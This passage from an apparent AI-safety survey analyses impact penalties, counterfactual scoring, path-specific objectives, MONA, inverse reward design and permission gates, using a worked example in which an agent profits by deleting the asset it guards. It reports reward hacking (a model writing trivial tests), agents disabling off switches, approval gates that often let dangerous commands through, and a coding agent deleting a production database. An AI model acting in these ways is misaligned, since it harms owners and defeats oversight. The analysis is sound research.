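Suppose an agent puts a vase on the belt. On that step the vase is still intact, so comparing the two states shows little harm. When the vase breaks later, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing on that step, so the baseline also includes a broken vase. To catch such delayed effects, the designer can simulate what happens from each state if the agent does nothing more, and compare the results. These simulations are called inaction rollouts.

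Turner and colleagues ran their rollouts up to a fixed step. An agent could exploit such a cut-off by installing a helper program that deletes the asset one step after the rollout ends. Krakovna and colleagues instead compare all later steps, with a discount. In the worked example, this removes the advantage of delaying deletion. A program that deletes the asset after a hundred steps incurs only 0.6 per cent of the penalty for immediate removal, but the agent's gain from removal shrinks by the same factor, so β still has to exceed 8.

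Rollouts do not help once the agent has set a delayed effect in motion. In an example from the 2020 paper, an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door. After that, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. The inaction baseline does better here because the comparison is with the agent staying at home, which would leave the vase intact, so the agent gains by closing the door.

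Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend starting the comparison at the beginning of the episode and relying on the task reward to prevent harmful offsetting. An agent that closes the door or puts the vase back on the belt is undoing its own earlier effect. The inaction baseline encourages both actions and the stepwise baseline encourages neither, so someone has to tell the agent which effects were the purpose of the task.

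The stepwise baseline also depends on inaction being harmless. A car on a winding road crashes if its driver does nothing, so an agent driving it incurs no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats, which the crash would have ruined anyway. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* still chose this baseline in 2025, on the grounds that it penalizes each action only once and never penalizes inaction. Never penalizing inaction is a drawback when an asset is under attack, because the agent incurs no penalty for failing to defend it.

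### Stopping changes that other people make

An impact penalty can also lead an agent to prevent changes it should leave to others. In another of the 2018 tests, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer, who eats it. The agent only has to reach a goal square, and can do so just as quickly without touching the dish. With the starting-state baseline, agents trained on relative reachability took the sushi off the belt, because many states become unreachable once someone has eaten it. The inaction and stepwise baselines removed this incentive, since the customer eats the sushi in those baselines too.

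The 2020 paper approaches the problem through future tasks. Side effects matter, it argues, because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. On each step the agent therefore receives an extra reward for the tasks it could still carry out. Each possible task is to reach some state, and a task that would take n steps adds γⁿ. That alone would make the agent take the sushi, because some future tasks involve sushi. The researchers therefore replace γⁿ with

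γ^max(n, n′),

where n′ is the number of steps the task would take if the agent had done nothing so far. The agent can lose reward by making a task harder than it would have been, but it can't gain by making one easier. They prove that in a world without chance, an agent with no other reward can then do no better than nothing at all.

The table gives the number of unwanted acts per episode. The vase here stands on the shortest path to the goal. The last column is for a puzzle in which an agent collecting coins can get two boxes permanently stuck.

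| Extra reward | Sushi taken | Vase broken | Box in corner | Boxes stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| For future tasks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| For future tasks, compared with inaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The comparison is harder when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a visitor who walks into the room knocks over a vase one time in ten. The agent should not interfere with the visitor in that one case, and should avoid breaking the vase itself in the other nine. An average over all ten cases does not distinguish the one from the nine, so the agent would need to know what would have happened on this particular occasion. Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to find that out except in a simulator.

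### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues' method, attainable utility preservation, replaces reachable states with attainable rewards. The designer supplies some auxiliary rewards, which the agent does not pursue. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and pursued only that reward afterwards. The agent then receives

R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing),

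where "nothing" is the action of doing nothing and λ is the weight. The baseline is stepwise, and the penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues include gains because of agents that are about to be switched off. An agent that disables its off switch keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it.

Suppose the only auxiliary reward in the worked example is 1 for each step the asset exists. The agent could collect 20 after doing nothing and 0 after removing the asset, so the fraction is 1. Removal then scores −2 − λ, and λ must exceed 8 to deter it.

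The method is attractive partly because the auxiliary rewards can be random, so the designer doesn't need to know what matters. But random rewards work badly in the worked example. Each one assigns random values between 0 and 1 to three states, in which the asset is guarded, unguarded or missing. Averaged over many such rewards, the penalty for removing the asset is about 0.34λ, incurred once, because the agent loses access to two of the three states. But a random reward also values a guarded asset differently from an unguarded one, so each step of guarding incurs a penalty of about 0.023λ, which adds up to 0.45λ over the whole task. Removal therefore scores better than guarding at every weight, and once λ passes about 53 the agent does nothing and neglects the asset.

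Turner and colleagues saw a related effect in their experiments. With low discount factors, the attainable rewards depended heavily on the agent's immediate surroundings, and agents incurred a substantial penalty just for moving.

Three of the five tests check whether an agent can reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person or disabling its off switch. The other two check whether it leaves a rescued vase off the conveyor belt and whether it lets a pallet reach the person waiting for it. The table shows which agents achieved the best outcome.

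| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No impact penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Attainable utility preservation | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Same, starting-state baseline | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Same, inaction baseline | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Same, losses only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

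The full method used 30 random rewards, though five were enough in the crate test. Every agent with a penalty in the table planned ahead with a perfect model of the grid. A version that learned without a model failed the off-switch test because it compared only one step ahead. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests with a stepwise baseline and a measure that counts gains, so the table is better evidence about baselines than about which of the two methods to choose. None of the five tests used a reward that included a penalty on an object's condition, so no agent had the worked example's motive for removing an object.

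### An asset that would have perished anyway

An agent that defends an asset also interferes with what the attackers are doing. Suppose a single attack at the end of the tenth step will destroy the asset unless the agent is guarding it at that moment. The next table uses the simple measure from before, which is 1 when the baseline contains the asset and the actual world does not, with β set to 1. It adds a policy of guarding for nine steps and standing down on the tenth.

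| Policy | No impact penalty | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard throughout | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Stand down for the attack | −4.33 | −16.30 | −4.33 | −4.33 |
| Neglect | −8.03 | −20 | −8.03 | −8.03 |
| Remove at once | −2 | −22 | −10.03 | −3 |

Only the starting-state baseline makes guarding the best policy. Under the inaction baseline, the asset would have been gone after ten steps, so losing it then incurs no penalty. The agent guards the asset to keep the damage low, then steps aside when the attack comes. Raising β does not change this. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent removes the asset at once unless β is above about 2.3, in which case it stands down for the attack.

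The inaction baseline works worse when the impact measure counts gains. The asset's existence after the tenth step then counts as a deviation, so the agent loses reward for having saved it, and the return from guarding falls to −21.97.

Using the starting state as the baseline can also cause problems. Like an absence charge, it gives the agent a motive to stop the owner from scrapping the asset. If the measure also counts new objects, the agent has a motive to remove anything that arrives later. Suppose the owner installs a second server on the first step. The agent would lose 20 over the task by leaving it alone and 2 by deleting it.

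### Spawners in SafeLife

Something similar happened in *SafeLife 1.0*. Its levels follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns points for building or clearing certain patterns. Fragile green patterns stand in the way, but they do not affect the reward. Some levels also contain spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random.

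The side-effect score compares the level after the agent has acted with the same level left alone. Because spawners are random, the researchers run each version for another 1,000 steps and record how often each place holds a cell of a given colour. The score is the amount of rearranging needed to turn one record into the other, so an agent that had no effect on the green patterns scores zero for green.

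The researchers trained some agents with a starting-state penalty, which subtracted λ when a cell departed from its starting value and gave λ back when the cell returned to it. Destroying a spawner changes one cell, while a spawner left alone can fill many, so this penalty favors destroying the spawner whenever the agent would lose more from the new cells. The researchers write that such an agent would rather destroy the spawners, but they don't support this with a count of spawners destroyed.

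An appendix does measure the loss of the yellow patterns. In the clearing task, agents without the penalty scored 0.09 for yellow, about what randomness alone produces. The score was 0.91 at λ = 0.5 and 0.87 at λ = 1. The researchers attribute the higher scores to agents destroying new patterns to restore the starting state. The scores don't distinguish between destroying spawners and clearing the cells around them. In the building task, the yellow score stayed near 0.1 until λ reached 1.5, when it rose to 0.27.

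At λ = 0.5, the same agents' score for green patterns improved slightly, from 0.28 to 0.23, so a researcher who looked only at that score would have thought the penalty was working.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested attainable utility preservation on SafeLife, using a single auxiliary reward that a neural network derived from random exploration. In building tasks with spawners, their agents caused 39 per cent as many side effects as agents with no penalty and earned 111 per cent as much reward. Agents with a starting-state penalty wandered about and usually earned nothing. On two of the three tasks without spawners, where the agent was the only source of change, the starting-state penalty led to fewer side effects than attainable utility preservation, but also less reward. The side-effect scores count only green cells.

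### Choosing the weight and computing the penalty

An impact penalty's weight is as hard to set in advance as any other penalty's. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues' agents became more cautious when the final weight rose from 0.1 to 0.5, and at higher weights they stopped moving. The 2019 paper suggests starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful. This is sensible when an idle agent is harmless. In the worked example, however, an idle agent neglects the asset, and as the designer lowered the weight, the agent would start removing the asset before the weight was low enough for it to guard the asset.

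Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight automatically after each observed violation. In one text game, their language-model agent had a violation rate of 12.7 per cent instead of 21.5 per cent, with no loss of reward. The method requires someone to recognise violations, and an overseer who did not count a missing asset as a violation would never raise the weight.

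Exact relative reachability is also hard to compute because it needs a distance for every pair of states. Ten servers give about a million pairs, and each additional server quadruples that number. Krakovna and colleagues propose using a sample of representative states instead. In their later work on future tasks, the exact method ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. Estimating the distances with a neural network worked on the puzzle, but agents trained this way still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for agents without the extra reward. Attainable utility preservation takes less computation because it needs only one value estimate for each auxiliary reward.

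### Tests on larger models

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) gave the box test to two large language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, without an impact penalty. Told only to reach the target efficiently, both mostly pushed the box down towards the corner. They did no better when they could review their attempts and write themselves new instructions but saw only the visible reward, and one wrote a rule never to move away from the goal. When they also received a one-bit warning after each dangerous move, both usually found the safe route within three rounds of three attempts. This shows that such models can use a signal about harm. However, the warnings came from the test's hidden performance function, so the experiment doesn't show where the signal would come from otherwise.

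For language models that work with office software, researchers have mostly measured side effects without a baseline state. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) lists the changes the user has authorised for each of 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, and counts any other change as collateral damage. Eleven models made unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent of all runs and in 12.8 per cent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Many of these runs involved ambiguous requests, and the model should have asked a question first. On unambiguous tasks, the models made unauthorised changes in 4.1 per cent of successful runs.

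A list of authorised changes avoids the need to work out what would have happened otherwise. Deleting the asset is unauthorised even if it would have perished the next day, and letting the owner scrap it is no violation. But an agent that stands by while attackers destroy the asset has made no change, so it commits no violation either.

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, apply a similar idea in training. Each tool in their simulated office has a declaration of whether it only reads data, makes a change that someone can correct, or does something irreversible, and the agent must ask the user before any irreversible act. Small models trained on examples of this completed far more tasks, but they only partly learned to ask before irreversible acts with tools they had not seen. In the first version, the models never saw the declarations and had learned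 to associate asking with the names of particular tools. Adding the declarations to the tool descriptions helped only a little.

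## Taking away the gain from removal

Absence charges and impact penalties must be larger than the agent's gain from removing the asset, so the designer has to know roughly how large that gain can become. Counterfactual scoring cancels the gain instead. After the agent removes the asset, the reward function keeps subtracting the damage that the asset would have suffered if the agent had left it in place, unguarded.

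### Charging for damage that never happened

In the worked example, an unguarded asset takes 1 damage per step, so removal scores −2 − 20 = −22. Guarding still scores −10 and neglect −20. Removal scores less than neglect by exactly the penalty for the removal itself, since the agent loses the same amount for damage either way. This holds at any discount factor and any weight on damage. It also holds when attacks get worse, because the charge rises with them, whereas a fixed absence charge of 1 failed once the asset lost 3 per step even with the best care.

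The forecast has to describe an unguarded asset, as the table shows.

| Charge on each step after removal | Amount | Score for removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −2 |
| Damage to a guarded asset | 0.2 | −6 |
| Damage to a guarded asset, plus effort | 0.5 | −12 |
| Damage to an unguarded asset | 1 | −22 |

If the reward function penalizes only the damage to a guarded asset, an agent that removes the asset still saves the effort of guarding it, so removal again brings more reward than guarding.

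The designer also has to decide when the imagined course of events begins. Earlier proposals start it before the agent acts. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) describes an agent told to maximise the reward that someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can put its own message in the envelope, but that doesn't change what the person would have written if the agent had stayed off. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) proves a similar result for rewards that depend on what would have happened if the agent had always followed a default policy.

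Those proposals stop an agent from influencing its own goal. But if the forecast for an asset also starts before the agent has acted, the agent can still gain by removing the asset. Suppose the agent carelessly exposes a server, and even the best care now loses 3 per step. The forecast assumes the agent never acted, so it predicts a loss of only 1 per step. Removing the server then scores −22, while keeping it scores −60. Starting the forecast at the moment of removal takes away this gain, because the forecast then includes the exposure that the agent caused.

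### When the forecast is wrong

Nobody can observe the damage to a deleted asset, so the charge has to come from a model. The model doesn't have to be very accurate. In this example, guarding beats removal as long as the model predicts damage of more than 0.4 per step, the same threshold as for an absence charge, so it can underestimate the damage by up to 60 per cent.

A model that is right on average can still fail, because the agent chooses which assets to remove. If the agent looks after a hundred servers and the model badly underestimates the damage to five of them, the agent gains by deleting those five. A model trained only on guarded servers can make this error. It may predict 0.2 per step for a deleted server, which brings back the −6 in the table. Data from after the deletion doesn't help much, because attackers who can't find a server move on and the logs show no attacks.

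If the asset would have been safe, a correct forecast gives a penalty of zero. Removal then scores −2 and leaving the asset alone scores 0, so the agent has no reason to delete it, but the margin is only 2. If deleting the asset frees storage that adds 0.2 per step to the main-task reward, removal gains 4, which exceeds the margin, and the agent deletes a safe asset. Counterfactual scoring cancels the gain from escaping the penalty, but it assigns no value to the asset's existence.

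If an asset would have perished without the agent's protection, the designer again has to decide how to score its absence, this time inside the forecast. In the previous section's example, an attack on the tenth step destroys the asset unless the agent is guarding it. If the forecast assigns zero damage to a destroyed asset, the charge stops after ten steps. Standing down for the attack then scores −4.33, against −10 for guarding, as it did under the inaction baseline. The designer can prevent this by charging 1 for each step on which the asset is missing in the forecast, but that is an absence charge, and the designer has to choose its size.

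### Cutting the path through existence

Causal influence diagrams show more generally what counterfactual scoring changes. They represent each quantity in a task as a point, with arrows from causes to effects. Leaving effort aside, the agent's action in the worked example affects the penalty along two paths. On the first, the action changes the asset's exposure, which changes the damage and therefore the penalty. On the second, the action changes whether the asset exists, and a missing asset incurs no penalty. The designer wants the agent to reduce the penalty by limiting the asset's exposure, but the agent can also reduce it along the second path by removing the asset.

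An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over a quantity if being able to set that quantity independently would change the total reward it can get. *Agent Incentives* (2021) shows that a diagram allows this incentive if and only if it has a path from the action through the quantity to the reward. Such a path does not guarantee that the agent has the incentive.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses this result to design training objectives. The paper calls a part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm deliberately. Under its objective, the agent evaluates each action as if the delicate part developed as it would under a default action. In the worked example, the delicate part is the asset's existence and the default is to leave the asset alone. This removes the arrow from action to existence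 and keeps the path through exposure.

The agent then evaluates removal as if it were certain to fail. A failed attempt scores −12.5, as in the first section, and guarding scores −10, so the agent guards.

In Farquhar and colleagues' example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long route earns 1 point. A short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent does so and earns 10. An agent with the path-specific objective treats the person as still standing there whatever it does, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long route. When made to act at random a tenth of the time, this agent sometimes pushed the person by accident and then took the short route. Similarly, once its asset was gone, such an agent would stop guarding it and have no reason to restore it.

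They suggest three ways to estimate how the delicate part develops: simulating a trusted default policy, applying a rule for how it usually changes, or assuming that it stays as it is. The last method is the crudest, but it may suit an asset's existence best. A simulation could predict that attackers will soon destroy the asset, which would release the agent from the penalty. The agent still needs a model of damage to an asset that may no longer exist. Experiments alone cannot in general identify path-specific effects that extend over several steps, though a simulator can calculate them.

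### Destruction without a motive

Cutting the path removes the agent's reason to destroy the asset, but also its reason to avoid destroying it by accident. Suppose a shortcut in the main task saves 0.5 points and has a 10 per cent chance of crushing the asset. The path-specific agent takes it, because it calculates its score as if the asset will survive. Under an absence charge of 1 per step, a crushed asset would lower the agent's score from −10 to −20. The shortcut would then lose 1 point on average to save 0.5, so the agent would take the longer route.

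A path-specific agent has no incentive to influence whether an asset exists, so it guards the asset against gradual damage but has no reason to prevent its outright destruction. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) counts an outcome as intentional only if it helps the agent obtain reward. By that standard the agent doesn't intend these losses, but the owner still loses the asset.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require stability, meaning that actions without a harmful motive are unlikely to do harm. They tested a case that lacks it, a simulated recommendation system whose users grow more interested in whatever topics it shows them. Treating the users' preferences as delicate slowed but did not stop their drift, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift. A server under attack is not stable enough for this method, though an archive in a locked room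 may be.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) instead cuts the paths that run through later steps. It trains each action only on the current step's reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be in future. The paper proves that the agent then has no incentive to control later states or rewards. In the worked example, removal loses 2 immediately and guarding loses 0.5, so the agent guards even if the overseer expresses no view.

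In one MONA experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. With MONA, it earned less training reward, but its code did much better on separate, high-quality tests. The overseer must judge an action without seeing its results, because approval based on outcomes can restore the incentive to game later steps.

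MONA doesn't address gains that arrive on the same step. If removing the asset lost the agent only 0.4, removal would beat guarding on that step, and only the overseer's disapproval could deter it. An agent trained with MONA may also fail to learn good plans that the overseer doesn't understand.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

All these methods require the designer to realise that the asset might disappear. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) addresses possibilities the designer never considered. Its agent treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and interprets it in light of the situations the designer wrote it for.

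They assume that a designer tends to write a reward that produces good behaviour in the training environment. Each state has features, such as being grass or dirt, and a candidate for the true reward is a list of weights *w* on those features. Let φ be the average amount of each feature that an agent encounters when it follows the written reward in training. The probability of a candidate, given the written reward, is then proportional to

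P(w) × exp(β w·φ) / Z(w),

where P(w) is the candidate's probability beforehand and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward that the designer could have written, so a candidate gets no credit for valuing all behaviour highly.

If the training environment contains no lava, the lava entry in φ is zero for every reward the designer could have written. Any weight on lava is multiplied by zero, so the written reward provides no evidence about lava.

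The researchers tested this in a grid world called Lavaland by measuring how often a robot entered lava. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava, 66.5 per cent dirt and 28.5 per cent grass. In the harder tests, the reward was 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The robot had no lava detector and instead received 50 numbers describing each square. The researchers fitted the reward to those numbers using 1,000 examples of familiar terrain.

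A robot often drove through lava when it followed the written reward literally, because the fitted reward gave lava an arbitrary value. A robot that inferred the possible true rewards and planned cautiously mostly avoided lava. All methods did worse when a program first classified each square as dirt, grass or target, because lava could be mistaken for the target. A program that classifies a deleted file as undamaged makes the same kind of mistake.

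### Why the planner has to be cautious

Suppose training never included a missing asset, and the agent considers weights of +1, 0 and −1 per step for its absence equally plausible. An agent that maximises its average score acts as if it were certain the weight was zero, the mean, and removes the asset for a score of −2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of plausible rewards and choose the plan that does best under the worst of them. Removal scores −22 under its worst weight, −1, so the agent guards the asset. It does so as long as at least one reward in the sample has a weight below −0.4 for absence.

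The agent can draw this conclusion only if its features distinguish a missing asset from an undamaged one. If the only features are damage and effort, both are zero when the asset is missing, so removal has the same value under every candidate. Guarding has an uncertain value, so caution makes removal more attractive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn more generally that a cautious planner tends to prefer options whose features are zero. Comparing each plan with the average features seen in training helped in their tests. That would not help here without a feature for the asset's existence, because less damage and less effort look like improvements under every sensible candidate.

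The training environment must also give the agent no way to remove assets. If the agent could delete them there, the written reward would lead it to do so, and the inference would be that the designer wanted deletion.

A planner of this kind avoids losing the asset whatever the cause, so it has reason to stop a fire as well as not to delete the asset itself. But it also avoids good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold, and they suggest asking the designer about unfamiliar states.

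More recent methods learn the possible rewards from examples of expert behaviour. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to two Atari games with only screen images as input. It also shows how an approximation can lose the uncertainty that a cautious planner depends on. On a grid of nine squares, an earlier method called AVRIL gave a standard deviation below 0.2 for the reward in five squares, where it should have been between 40 and 64. If the uncertainty about the reward for a missing asset were understated in the same way, the planner would assign almost no risk to losing the asset.

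*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) also treats uncertainty about a reward as a sign that the reward may be wrong. When an asset is missing and its uncertain reward is zero, the correction has to subtract from the reward, because multiplying zero by a factor below 1 leaves it at zero.

### Bans and permission

A designer can also leave the reward as it is and forbid removal, which works if the agent has no way around the ban. Agents need to delete some things, so a full ban is often impractical, and many systems instead ask a person before an irreversible action. *Magentic-UI* (2025) has a language model check whether a proposed action could cause irreversible changes or be complicated to undo, and asks for human approval if the model is unsure. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement that blocks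 some actions, allows low-risk ones automatically and sends the rest to a person. It warns that people who get too many requests approve them without thinking.

Measurements support that warning. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among a coding agent's requests. Only 13.6 per cent refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful than real users because they weren't working on their own projects. But real users approve 97 per cent of requests, though most of those requests are probably harmless.

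A gate that fails often enough gives the agent a reason to attempt removal. In the first section, an attempt was worthwhile if it succeeded more than 24 per cent of the time, even though a failed attempt lost the agent 2 points. The testers let through 86 per cent of dangerous commands, well above that threshold, and the classifier let through 11 per cent. But a refused request may lose the agent only one step of guarding. The threshold then falls to about 6 per cent, and even the classifier lets through enough to make an attempt worthwhile.

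### Letting the asset burn

Permission systems check actions, so they can't stop an agent from losing an asset by doing nothing, which requires no request. Suppose deletion is impossible, but an unguarded asset catches fire and is gone after three steps. The agent loses 2.85 by letting it burn and 10 by guarding it. Letting it burn scores higher whenever the fire takes 13 steps or fewer. A shield that blocks neglect would help, as would an absence charge of 1 per step, which would lower the score for letting the asset burn from −2.85 to −20. Counterfactual scoring would not help unless it also charged for absence, because the unguarded asset in the forecast burns down too.

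An agent can also remove an asset through a series of steps that each look harmless, such as cancelling a server's backups and then turning off the renewal of its lease. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues studied this problem with requests to send, share or buy things in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026). In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a report, then asks to send the report to the auditor. The request looks fine on its own because the recipient and the tool are permitted.

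Eighty volunteers each judged twelve such requests, half of them violations. The table shows how often they approved a violation.

| What the reviewer saw | Violations approved |
|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% |

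Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Stating the combined effect did not help with violations that depended on a chain of steps.

The researchers also built a monitor that tracks where each file came from and automatically blocks suspicious actions. In tests with two small language models, it reduced harmful outcomes from 52 to 6 out of 120 runs for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. Removing the monitor's memory of earlier steps cut its detection of violations that depended on those steps from 86 to 20 per cent. Because the monitor works from a record of the agent's tool calls, it could catch the cancelled backups and the lapsed lease if the user's rules covered them. It would have much less evidence if the agent let the asset burn.

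### Deletion that someone can undo

Making deletion reversible gives the owner time to notice a mistake. At PocketOS, a coding agent trying to get past an obstacle in a test environment deleted the production database along with its volume-level backups. The deletion took one request and nine seconds, according to the founder's account in the AI Incident Database. Nothing in the account suggests that the agent was avoiding a penalty on the database's condition. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that the hosting provider recovered the data and extended its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours.

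A delay before deletion becomes permanent protects the owner's data but doesn't remove the agent's motive to delete it. Suppose the penalty stops as soon as the asset goes into the recycle bin, and the owner restores it *n* steps later. The agent loses 2 reward for the deletion but avoids *n* steps of guarding, so it gains whenever *n* is 5 or more, and it can delete the asset again after each restoration. The reward function should therefore treat an asset in the recycle bin as unguarded and keep subtracting 1 per step until someone restores it.

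A backup that the agent cannot reach also works against indirect removal, because the owner can restore a file whether the agent deleted it or let the machine burn. It doesn't help with a painting or anything else that has no adequate copy.

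## Network defence: protecting machines by taking them offline

Agents trained to defend computer networks can have a strong reason to disconnect servers. Disconnecting a server does less lasting harm than deleting it, because the owner can reconnect it later, but its users lose the service in the meantime. The agents learn in simulators, and *Less is more?* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) reports that at least 32 of these exist. On each step, an attacker tries to take over more of the network and the defender responds, for instance by restoring a machine from a clean copy or setting up a decoy that looks like an easy target.

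The reward usually includes a condition penalty, so the defender loses points for every machine the attacker controls. An attacker can't break into a machine it can't reach, so a clean machine can't add to the penalty while it is isolated or shut down. The machine still exists, but taking it offline has the same effect on the reward as removing it, and the defender can often choose how long it stays offline.

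### A charge for every active defence

*Learning automated defense strategies using graph-based cyber attack simulations* (Nyberg and Johnson, 2023) describes this problem in a game where an attacker tries to capture targets called flags. A defender whose only goal was to protect the flags could maximise its reward by immediately shutting off access to the entire system, which would stop the attacker but also leave ordinary users without service.

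Nyberg and Johnson's simulator represents the network as a graph of attack steps and defences. An attack step, such as guessing a password, takes the attacker some time and opens up further steps. A defence, such as a firewall rule, blocks the attack steps that depend on it. The defender loses 1 point per time step for each active defence and receives a one-off penalty for each captured flag. Nyberg and Johnson set the flag penalty at 1.5 times the total time all the attack steps would take, so that losing a flag is worse than enabling one defence at the start.

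The charge for active defences works like an absence charge, because it grows with the length of the shutdown. However, the episode and the charge both end when the attacker has nothing left to reach. Suppose the defender can enable one defence per step, and two defences are enough to protect the flags but leave the attacker 100 steps of harmless work elsewhere. With those two, the defender loses 1 on the first step and 2 on each of the other 99, or 199 without discounting. If it instead enables ten defences that together shut off everything, it loses 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 and the episode ends. The shutdown scores better, although on a real network the ten defences would stay active and keep users out. If every episode lasted 100 steps, the shutdown would lose 955.

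### What the CAGE 2 penalties offset

Many researchers test defenders on CAGE 2, the second in a series of public competitions. It simulates a manufacturing plant's network of 13 machines, divided into user, enterprise and operational sections. The operational section contains a server that production depends on. *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (Sandoval, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2025) lists four penalties. The last column compares each one with the penalty for restoring a machine.

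| Event | Penalty | Compared with one restoration |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker holds a user machine | 0.1 per step | Restoring is worthwhile if it prevents more than 10 steps of this |
| Attacker holds a server | 1 per step | Restoring is worthwhile if it prevents more than 1 step of this |
| Attacker disrupts the operational server | 10 per step | One step is as bad as 10 restorations |
| Defender restores a machine | 1 each time | |

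Sandoval and colleagues explain that the restoration penalty simulates the disruption that restoring a machine causes in a working system. Without it, the defender could restore machines constantly and lose no points. It is also the only one of the four penalties that covers harm the defender does to users. The 10-point penalty also concerns lost service, but applies only when the attacker causes the loss.

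Suppose the defender could also shut down the operational server for a one-time penalty of 1 point, the same as for a restoration. Preventing one step of disruption would save it 10 points. To cover the worst case, a penalty for the server's absence would have to exceed 11 points per step, because the defender can lose 1 point per step when the attacker holds the server and another 10 when the attacker disrupts it.

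CAGE 2 avoids this problem because it has no action for isolating a machine or shutting it down. Its "remove" action only ends malicious processes. According to *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the attacker also always keeps access to one user machine, which the defender cannot restore, because otherwise trivial defence strategies would work. *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) examined two defenders from the competition and found that they generally cleared an intrusion within one or two steps. The designers wanted this behaviour, but it is little evidence of whether the defenders would take machines offline if they could.

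The penalties can still lead defenders to neglect user machines. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that restoring a user machine carries the same penalty as leaving it to the attacker for ten steps, even though the attacker has to pass through the user machines to reach anything more valuable. In the paper's tests on a faster version of CAGE 2, defenders trained with the standard penalties made about 57 restorations of enterprise machines per 100-step episode and only 16 of user machines.

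A simpler reward reversed this pattern. It gave the defender a point whenever the attacker was still confined to the user section and held no machines beyond its permanent foothold. Defenders trained this way restored user machines 63 times and enterprise machines 3 times, and the attacker's privileged access to the enterprise section fell sharply. But the attacker disrupted the operational server 0.28 times per episode, compared with 0.03 times under the standard penalties. The large penalty for disruption did protect that server, but it left the machines around it worse off.

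### A floor under availability

A designer can also set a minimum for how much of the network must stay available. CyberBattleSim, a simulator from Microsoft, originally came with a defender that could not learn and that wiped and reinstalled machines at random. An availability limit stopped it from locking out the attacker by reinstalling everything at once. *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (Kunz, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) added a defender that learns. It can reinstall machines, block or allow types of traffic, and stop or start services, so unlike a CAGE 2 defender, it can take parts of the network out of use.

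The defender's reward on each step is minus whatever the attacker has just gained, so its best possible score is zero. This reward alone would favour locking down the network, so Kunz and colleagues required the defender to keep at least 60 per cent of it available. If availability fell below that level, the defender lost 5,000 points and the episode ended.

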